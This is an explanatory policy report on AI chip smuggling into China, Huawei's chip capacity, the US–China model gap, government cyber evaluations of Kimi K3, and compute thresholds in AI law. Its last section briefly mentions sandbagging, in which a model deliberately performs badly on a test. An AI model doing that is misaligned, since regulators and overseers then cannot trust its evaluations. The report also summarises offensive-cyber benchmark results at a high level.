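Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. The most detailed estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that 660,000 "H100-equivalents" had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It converts each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing the chip's top speed on 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. The central estimate is about equal to xAI's computing power at the time and about two fifths of OpenAI's, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts at 1.7 million.

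To estimate how many chips were smuggled, Epoch AI started with those that prosecutors and journalists say disappeared from legitimate supply chains. These cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and the two largest, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of that. Epoch AI then adjusted the total for incorrect allegations and undetected smuggling.

The estimate depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Suppose 150,000 H100-equivalents actually arrived in the known cases. If investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, as Epoch AI's central estimate assumes, the true total is 600,000. If they detect a tenth, it is 1.5 million, and if they detect 80%, it is less than 190,000. The central rate is an educated guess, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

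The other method starts from the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000). This gave a central estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the cases. The two methods agree fairly well, but their ranges are so wide that they were almost certain to overlap.

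Earlier estimates are lower but similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings that gave quantities implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. ChinaTalk later projected the CNAS estimate into 2025, and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method, so the three estimates are not independent.

The highest recent figure comes from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, say the firm's data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. To turn power into a number of chips, one can divide it by each chip's share of its server's power, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* does for OpenAI. An H100 takes about 1.25 kilowatts on this basis, not counting cooling:

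1.5 GW ÷ 1.25 kW = 1.2 million H100s

Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips use about 1.8 kilowatts each, so the same 1.5 gigawatts would run only about 830,000 of them. Each is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so together they would equal about two million H100s. If the 1.5 gigawatts includes cooling, all these counts fall by perhaps a quarter.

| Estimate | Period | Main evidence | Central figure | 90% range |
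|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | Press reports and online listings | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | CNAS estimate, projected forward | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | Known cases and Chinese sellers | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Nanos and colleagues | To late 2026 | Supply-chain and trade data | Over 1.5 GW, or very roughly 1.2 million H100s | – |

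The SemiAnalysis figure and Epoch AI's central estimate could both be right, because the SemiAnalysis figure covers most of an extra year. Much of SemiAnalysis's evidence is private. Its public evidence is trade statistics, which it calls "infallible", but they need careful reading. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China, partly because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them. An ordinary server shipped through Malaysia would therefore add to the gap.

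Prices are better evidence. According to Nanos and colleagues, the Indonesian and Malaysian trade figures imply an average of $350,000 to $450,000 per server, which suggests that many contained AI chips. They put the value of this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 each, that would buy 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips if every server held eight. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the difference would pay for about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

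Even counts of legal chips can be hard to reconcile. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November, waiting to enter the mainland. At $30,000 each, they would have cost $18 billion, but Nvidia's licensed sales of that chip family to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter to October.

On Epoch AI's central estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, so smuggling had increased the total by half. With the compute in the largest training runs growing fourfold a year, having half as much again is worth:

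log 1.5 ÷ log 4 ≈ 0.3 years

Smuggling would then have saved China between three and four months. At the top of Epoch AI's range, where smuggled chips outnumber the rest, it would have saved more than six months. Smuggling on this scale seriously weakens a policy that aims for a lead of one or two years, but does not cancel the policy's effect.

### Prosecutions and Huang's testimony

In March 2026, the Justice Department charged three men connected with the server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the men diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to an intermediary that was sending them to China. The indictment specifies only $510 million worth that arrived there, in April and May 2025, but it also says that most of the intermediary's orders went to China.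 Epoch AI therefore counted between half and all of the servers as having reached China. The evidence is stronger in the much smaller Hao Global case, where a plea deal indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China.

Bloomberg found that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. This discrepancy in the records doesn't establish whether the other 50,000 are in China.

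Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has changed his account of chip diversion. In May 2025, he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of Nvidia's latest systems weighed nearly two tonnes, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). In March 2026, Senators Warren and Banks asked the Commerce Secretary to investigate whether such remarks had misled officials deciding on Nvidia's export licences.

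Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smuggling was happening, and he blamed the many layers of the supply chain (Cirrone, 2026, *Huang believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China*). He said Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. Mollman reports that Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025, after its inspectors got the impression that Megaspeed did not want them to look inside some boxes. Warren accused Huang of lying about diversion, which he denied.

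Huang's admission is strong evidence that smuggling happens, because he had good reason to deny it. But it doesn't show whether the estimate of 300,000 chips or the estimate of a million is closer. Nvidia's accounts don't show this either. In fiscal 2025, the company billed 18% of its revenue to customers in Singapore but shipped less than 2% there.

### Checking where a chip is

Ansari points out that export controls rely on someone being able to verify where a chip goes and who uses it after the sale, but include no way to do so. Location checks would provide part of that verification.

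In the usual design, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Since no signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, the time limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance ≈ 150 km × reply time in milliseconds

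If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. It could be in Malaysia but not in mainland China. Slow networks make a chip look farther away than it is, so an innocent owner may sometimes have to explain a late reply.

Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence, a tool to help detect smuggling and locate its chips. The main proposal to make such checks compulsory is the Chip Security Act, which the Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. Members of both parties introduced a House version the same month. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require a location check on controlled chips before export. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved to an unauthorised place or that someone had tampered with the check. Like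 the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

A location check would help officials decide which data centres to visit. It cannot show who is using a chip, so it would not expose a Chinese company that rents computing power in Malaysia. A rule for new exports would not cover chips already in China, and a government with good engineers might defeat the check on chips in its possession. Ansari thinks the realistic aim is hardware that shows signs of tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors rely on, rather than tamper-proof hardware. BIS would still have to send inspectors when a chip stopped responding.

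### What Huawei can replace

If Huawei could make enough good chips, it would hardly matter how many Nvidia chips reached China. Huawei has already overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, measured by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The shift came after official sales of Nvidia's H20 stopped, and it reflects Nvidia's absence as much as Huawei's growth.

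Huawei makes fewer chips than Nvidia and each one is slower. Multiplying the two differences, Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that it produces about one twenty-fifth as much computing power. Memory is the main limit. Epoch AI expects Huawei to have one eleventh as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Nvidia in 2028, by which time Nvidia will get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte:

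11 × 9 ≈ 100

Huawei would then produce about 1% of Nvidia's total. Even if it also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11%. Huawei hopes to catch up by stacking circuits vertically, since it cannot print them as finely, but the first Ascend chip made this way is not due until 2030.

These forecasts compare two companies rather than two countries. Nvidia sells its chips worldwide, and both countries have other chip designers. The 2028 forecast also depends on how quickly Chinese factories learn to make advanced memory. But Huawei's own decisions suggest that its chips are scarce. In September 2026 it shelved plans to sell AI chips abroad because Chinese demand exceeded supply, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). American suppliers are therefore unlikely to lose many foreign customers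 to Huawei for now.

A comparison of individual sites gives a similar result. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China by AI computing capacity. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to estimate that the site has roughly 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Chinese site holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, which implies about 1.2 million at Colossus 2.

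Horinger's chips also need more electricity. The site uses an estimated 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, about 1.7 times as much as servers with real H100s. The extra electricity costs money but may not hold China back much, because China has plenty of power. Epoch AI projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, which would still be an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

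CSIS judged that China could match the largest American cluster when that cluster had about 100,000 chips. Colossus 2 is now more than ten times that size. China could still build a larger cluster than the one at Horinger from Nvidia chips, or train a model across several sites, so Horinger's size does not limit what a Chinese developer can use.

Developers also need software that gets good performance from the chips. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. By contrast, Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, call Huawei's system "already mature". On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released versions of several of its basic programs for Ascend chips. Shan and Patel expect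 DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, or even 2027.

In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. This shows that Huawei's chips can run a finished model for real customers. Training a frontier model on them is harder because thousands of chips must work together for weeks, while small groups of chips can answer users separately.

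Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the Chinese company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If that is true, China can train large models without Nvidia. Outsiders would still need to know how long the training took and how good the model was to judge how much the lack of better chips held Meituan back.

Huawei can supply useful chips, but it had to turn away foreign buyers in 2026. That does not fit a Huawei executive's claim in August 2025, reported in Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American restrictions. CFR calculates that three million H200s would have given China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Nvidia's licensed sales were far below that number.

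### The gap in computing power and the gap in models

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The estimate comes from customs records and counts chips by location, so China's share leaves out any chips that Chinese companies rent in countries such as Malaysia.

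The gap between models is smaller than the gap in chips might lead one to expect. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and by between four and 14 months at different times. With 7.2 times as much compute on the American side, the earlier rough formula predicts a much longer delay:

log 7.2 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.4 years, or 17 months

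Chinese developers have evidently made up some of the difference. They may have concentrated their chips in fewer projects, used them more efficiently, rented more chips abroad, or learned from American models through published research and distillation. The formula also depends on models improving in step with compute, which is only roughly true.

In computer security, the gap between open-weight and closed models narrowed in the first half of 2026. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes the British AI Security Institute's first public analysis of this gap. The institute tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on individual security skills at four levels of difficulty and on long attacks against simulated networks.

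A newer Chinese model soon gave evaluators a better comparison. On 16 July 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. A week after the release, UK AISI and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

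The evaluators used two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model earns points for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running any code on the target computer. The other test was The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack that Mythos Preview completed in April.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
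|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Well above Kimi K3 |
| Flaws on which the model could run any code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | – | 1 | 6 and 7 |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the zero for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3's zero successes in 41 attempts are strong evidence of a gap, since a model with a true success rate above about 7% would probably have succeeded at least once. The single complete attack is weaker evidence, because a model that succeeds 40% of the time would still manage no more than one success in ten attempts about 5% of the time. The average number of steps across those ten attempts is more informative, and also puts Kimi K3 far behind.

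The size of the lag depends on the test. In July, Kimi K3 did slightly better on The Last Ones than April's second-best model, which trailed only Mythos Preview. This suggests a lag of a little over three months, while the ExploitBench results suggest a longer one. The tests came before the OpenAI models that took over the better-defended Zero Energy network, so the leading American models have advanced since.

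The evaluators called their results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited which tests they could run, and the model's overall cyber score is based only on ExploitBench, while other models' scores are based on many more tasks. The Last Ones is also easier to attack than a well-defended real network. The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards, but customers get those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For someone who wants to break into a badly defended network, the weaker Chinese model might therefore be more useful than a stronger American one that refuses.

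### DeepSeek and the argument over efficiency

Critics of chip controls have pointed to DeepSeek since its V3 model appeared in December 2024. DeepSeek's technical report says that training V3 took 2.8 million hours of work on Nvidia H800 chips, which would cost $5.6 million at rental prices. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives:

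6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The H800 has the same top speed as the H100 on 16-bit arithmetic. At that speed, 2.8 million hours would provide about 10²⁵ FLOP, three times what the run needed. Real training runs often achieve about a third of full speed, so DeepSeek's numbers are plausible. The $5.6 million covers only the final run and leaves out earlier experiments, staff and the price of the chips. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests.

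One reading is that Chinese engineers overcame the controls by learning to do more with fewer and slower chips. CSIS had called this an obvious strategy for China, since chip restrictions matter less when an algorithm needs less computing power. Kimi K3 also fits this reading. Three and a half years after the first controls, a Chinese company could build a model of nearly three trillion parameters that outperformed earlier open-weight models on the security tests.

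Supporters of controls reply that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which American rules had allowed until October 2023. V3 is therefore better evidence of a large gap in the 2022 rule than of what a developer can do under the tighter rules that followed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than a lack of money. American developers can also use DeepSeek's efficient methods.

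The two readings make different predictions:

| What to look at | If efficiency has beaten the controls | If the controls keep Chinese models behind | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model lag as the compute gap widens | Steady or shrinking | Growing, perhaps after a delay | Shrank for open-weight models in security in early 2026; later American models have moved ahead again |
| What Chinese buyers will pay for restricted chips | Little more than the normal price | Much more | Well above normal in several smuggling cases |
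| Effect of a large new supply of chips | Little change in the lag | A shorter lag within a year or so | Too early to tell, since H200 deliveries began in August |
| Work that needs the most computing | No worse than other work | Especially weak | Public data are too thin |

The prices are the clearest evidence for the second reading. Epoch AI lists one case in which chips with a manufacturer's price of about $50 million sold for $103 million, and another in which $180 million worth sold for $230 million. Chinese companies would not pay so much if efficiency had made more chips unnecessary. But high prices show only that these companies value extra chips, which they might want for serving more customers rather than training better models.

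The lag alone does not show that export controls caused it, since some of it would probably exist without them. American companies led in large language models before October 2022 and have had more money to spend. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

A fairer test would compare Chinese developers with companies elsewhere that have about as many chips but are allowed to buy more. If the Chinese models were equally good, the amount of compute would explain more of the lag than anything peculiar to China. If they were clearly better, the result would support the efficiency argument, unless the Chinese companies had relied more on distillation. Researchers would need to know how much compute each developer used, including for failed experiments and on rented chips, and run the same unpublished tests on every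 model. Chinese and American companies keep most of their compute figures secret.

The H200 sales could have provided another test. If Nvidia had supplied hundreds of thousands of chips to a few known companies, researchers could have watched whether those companies' next models closed the gap. Since Nvidia stopped selling in November, too few chips may have been sold to show much.

The controls have left China short of chips despite smuggling, and Huawei is unlikely to end the shortage before 2028. Chinese developers have still stayed closer to the frontier than would be expected from their share of the world's chips. The controls may be adding several months to their lag, but nobody has measured the effect.

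## Does training compute identify the dangerous models?

Most laws and bills on frontier models so far use a training-compute threshold, which covers any model trained with more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP). Lawmakers are worried about what a model can do, but the threshold measures how much computation was used to train it.

### Why laws count operations

Chip rules already used operations per second, and multiplying a chip's speed by its running time gives a total number of operations (FLOP). This total appeals to lawmakers mainly because a developer can estimate it before training starts, from the size of the model and the amount of text. Developers have to do this anyway to book chips and set a budget. A government that wants a developer to guard the weights during training needs a measure that works this early, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist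 yet and forecasts of a model's abilities are unreliable.

Outsiders can also check compute without seeing the model. Suppose a cloud company rents 10,000 H100s to a developer for 30 days, or 2.6 million seconds. At full 16-bit speed, the chips can perform:

10,000 × 989 trillion × 2.6 million ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations

The chips can do about twice as many operations with 8-bit numbers. The developer cannot have passed 10²⁶ operations on those chips, whatever it was training. But it might have rented more chips elsewhere, so a regulator would need records from every provider.

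### The first-filter defence

The fullest defence of these thresholds comes from Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, written at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. They concede that training compute is a very crude guide to risk. More compute usually lowers a model's loss, a lower loss usually brings more abilities, and more abilities usually bring more danger, but each link is loose. If each had a correlation of 0.8 and their errors were unrelated, the correlation between compute and danger would be only:

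0.8³ ≈ 0.5

Heim and Koessler would therefore use the threshold only to select models for a closer look. The developer of a model above the threshold would notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. The results would determine which safeguards the model needs, and a developer whose model proved harmless could drop the early precautions. The European Union similarly requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users to assess the risks they create, although having many users doesn't prove that a platform does harm.

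They also argue that a developer can train a model to do badly on a known test, but cannot easily cut training compute without making the model worse. They add that a threshold spares small developers, because compute costs money. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that the computing for a single training run cost about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶.

This defence deals better with harmless models that cross the threshold, whose developers do some unnecessary testing, than with dangerous models that stay below it, because nobody has to run the test that would reveal the danger. That is a reason to set a first filter low. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could leave a roughly tenfold margin for later improvements to finished models.

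### The thresholds in force and in Congress

| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Compute line | Main duties or powers above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, keep the model secure |
| California's SB 53 | In force | 10²⁶ | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents; large companies must also publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks |
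| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 10²⁶ | Similar to California's |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Not passed | 10²⁶ | Government may stop a model in an emergency; the largest companies need audits and outside assessments |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | 10²⁶, plus a minimum revenue | Publish a plan for catastrophic risk and obtain an outside audit |
| 2025 federal evaluation bill | Not passed | 10²⁶ | Take part in government testing and hand over code, data and weights on request |

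Crossing the European threshold creates only a presumption of "systemic risk". As Heim and Koessler explain, a developer can argue that its model poses no such risk even though it has crossed the threshold. The Commission can also apply the rules to a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its training data and number of users. Developers have two weeks to notify the Commission. They should count all the computing meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and producing artificial training data.

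European governments have argued about the 10²⁵ threshold for more than a year. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies. By April 2026, the Commission still had not committed to a change, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that the amendments that took effect in 2026 postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, but that category depends on how people use a system, not on training compute. In September, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed 10²⁵ as the European threshold in force.

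California's law, as recorded in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Legislators also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend updates each year, starting by January 2027. The department must favour definitions that a developer can apply before training and that outsiders can verify, and compute meets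 both conditions much better than tests of ability do.

New York's original law covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computing to train. It also covered models made by distillation, or training on another model's outputs, if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the changes. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law adopts California's definition of a covered model, which has no explicit rule on distillation. Unlike California, New York exempts universities doing academic research, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

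Bills in Congress now usually start from a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The July version of the FRONTIER Act counts the original training run and any later substantial modification (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The Great American AI Act draft adds a minimum revenue, even for its basic category of "frontier developers" (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). The 2025 evaluation bill would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but only Congress could approve it (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Congress might well act more slowly than the technology changes. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

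Three bills now lead the debate, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026): a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models. Unlike the July FRONTIER Act, they would also leave stronger state laws in place, so the state thresholds could matter for years. The SAFE AI Act would let federal officials make a company limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models". If officials applied that to computing power, a count of operations could become a limit on training as well as a reason for closer scrutiny.

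### One model under two laws

Consider a model with 400 billion parameters, all of them active, that a developer trains on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Running at full speed, 10,000 H100s would take about six weeks to train the model. Its training compute is well above the European threshold, so a developer that offers it in Europe must notify the Commission and assess its risks. But it is only 36% of the American threshold, so neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would cover the model, however large the company.

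Further training could change that, because California counts reinforcement learning. The developer would cross the threshold by adding another 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations, about 1.8 times the original run. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised against counting training after the main run, partly because it usually took about 1% as much computing, and rarely more than 14%. Their advice now looks dated for developers that use a lot of reinforcement learning.

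Better algorithms raise a different problem. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much compute to reach a given level of ability. After two years, a capability that once took 10²⁶ operations would take:

10²⁶ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵

The new model would be almost as far below the American line as the European line is. Threefold is an assumption, and Heim and Koessler found only a few studies that measured the rate, so it is worth trying others:

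| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after two years | Time until the capability falls below the European line |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 5 times | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 years |
| 10 times | 10²⁴ | 1 year |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the compute needed for the capability falls below the American threshold immediately and below the European threshold within a few years. Cheaper chips also make the capability easier to reach. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, that would cut the cost of a $70 million training run to about $4 million in two years.

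A regulator could lower the threshold as the capability takes less compute to reach, but the rule would then cover more and more small companies and universities. The regulator could instead raise the threshold to keep up with the largest training runs. If those runs grow fourfold a year, the threshold would rise 16-fold in two years while the compute needed for the same capability fell ninefold, so the ratio between the two would grow 144-fold.

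Whether a regulator should raise or lower the compute threshold depends on what it is looking for. If it wants to find new dangers, it should raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow, because unfamiliar abilities are most likely to appear first in those runs. Finding every model with a known dangerous ability would require it to keep lowering the threshold. The European law's wording favours the first aim, because it defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, but the threshold in the law stays the same until the Commission changes it.

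### Hooker's critique and later objections

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, by the AI researcher Sara Hooker (2024), is the best-known criticism of these thresholds. It argues that no government had given a scientific reason for choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, and that nobody can reliably predict which dangers will appear at which scale. Compute thresholds also ignore safety training, so two models trained with the same number of operations fall on the same side of the line even if only one of them refuses dangerous requests.

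Much of Hooker's evidence concerns small models that beat large ones. On a public leaderboard, the best score for a model with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. These comparisons show rapid progress, but they weaken the case for compute thresholds less than they seem to, because training compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters. A developer who trained the 8-billion-parameter model on 22 times as much text as BLOOM would use just as much compute.

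DeepSeek's models are a better example. The main training run for V3 used about a third of the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations, yet R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests. R1 would have passed the threshold only if its further training had used about twice as much computing as V3. That seems unlikely, so R1 was probably below every general threshold in use, even though it was close to the frontier of its time.

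Supporters of thresholds accept that models need less compute over time to reach a given ability. Sastry and colleagues expected progress in hardware and software to weaken many controls based on compute. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that smaller models sometimes outperform larger ones, but that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. This is a good reason to watch the largest training runs for new abilities, but it doesn't help a regulator deal with models that acquire the same abilities a year or two later with less compute.

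Distillation widens the gap between compute and ability. Imagine that a developer trains a model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens written by a much stronger model, which uses 100 billion parameters for each token:

| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the text | 2 × 100 billion × 2 trillion | 4.0 × 10²³ |
| Training the small model | 6 × 10 billion × 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²³ |
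| Total | | 5.2 × 10²³ |

Even counting the compute used to generate the training text, as European rules suggest, the total is about a nineteenth of the European threshold. Training the stronger model was the expensive step, and the small model's developer may have had no part in it. New York's original clause on distillation addressed this problem directly, but it would have missed this example, which would cost well under the clause's $5 million threshold.

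A general compute threshold is harder to apply to specialised models. President Biden's executive order set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Hooker reports that one protein model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded this threshold sixfold but did not seem more dangerous than earlier ones. Galactica, a general science model, could work with biological sequences but did not count as a biological model. Heim and Koessler are also unsure that compute thresholds suit biology. Specialised biological tools need about a hundredth as much compute as general-purpose models, so a low threshold would cover many laboratories.

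The small military models that Gupta and Reddie describe fall even further below the threshold. A model with five million parameters would have to train on more than 300 quadrillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations. The American laws apply only to general-purpose models, so this is an argument for other rules for weapons, not for dropping the threshold for general-purpose models.

A developer or user can also get more from a finished model by letting it do more computing on each question. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers at once might take only 10²⁴ in one that makes many attempts or reasons at length. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, considers this a serious but limited threat to thresholds, since an older model may be unable to make good use of vast amounts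 of extra computing. Counting this computing toward the legal threshold would be awkward, because the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. Ord suggests adding a second, smaller threshold as a possible fix.

Some developers may deliberately structure their training to stay under a compute threshold, and clearer rules for counting compute can reduce this but not prevent it. Thresholds also give honest developers a reason to use less compute, as Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues. This effect is probably small at the leading companies, because training more efficiently already saves them far more money than the reports California requires would cost.

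### How many models cross the lines

In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in Europe that its developer had officially reported as above 10²⁵, and a few others that outside estimates put above it. No developer had officially reported a model above 10²⁶. Later, the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* counted three models that met California's thresholds. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold in the coming months.

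*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a range of 103 to 306, and 81 models above 10²⁶. Raising the European threshold from 10²⁵ to the American 10²⁶ would therefore exclude about half of these models. With so many models above the threshold, compute matters less as a first filter, and regulators need another way to decide which models to examine thoroughly.

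Compute predicts some things well. The scaling laws link it closely to loss, and Hooker notes that coding ability has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute. Other abilities have improved much more erratically, and researchers often fit their formulas to fewer than 100 models. To find out whether compute predicts danger today, they would need to compare training FLOP with results on tests such as the Zero Energy network attack. Outsiders cannot do this properly because companies keep most of their compute figures secret. Requiring developers by law to report the figures to a regulator would provide some of the missing evidence, even if the threshold turned out to be in the wrong place.

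### Other ways to choose models

Testing models' abilities directly would come closer to measuring what lawmakers care about. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 already does this for computer attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra's success against Zero Energy is much better evidence of danger than any count of operations. But a poor result doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, because small changes in wording can change its score. Heim and Koessler also warn of "sandbagging", in which a company or the model itself deliberately does badly on a test. A regulator that relied only on tests would need to know which of thousands of models to test, and would learn nothing before training.

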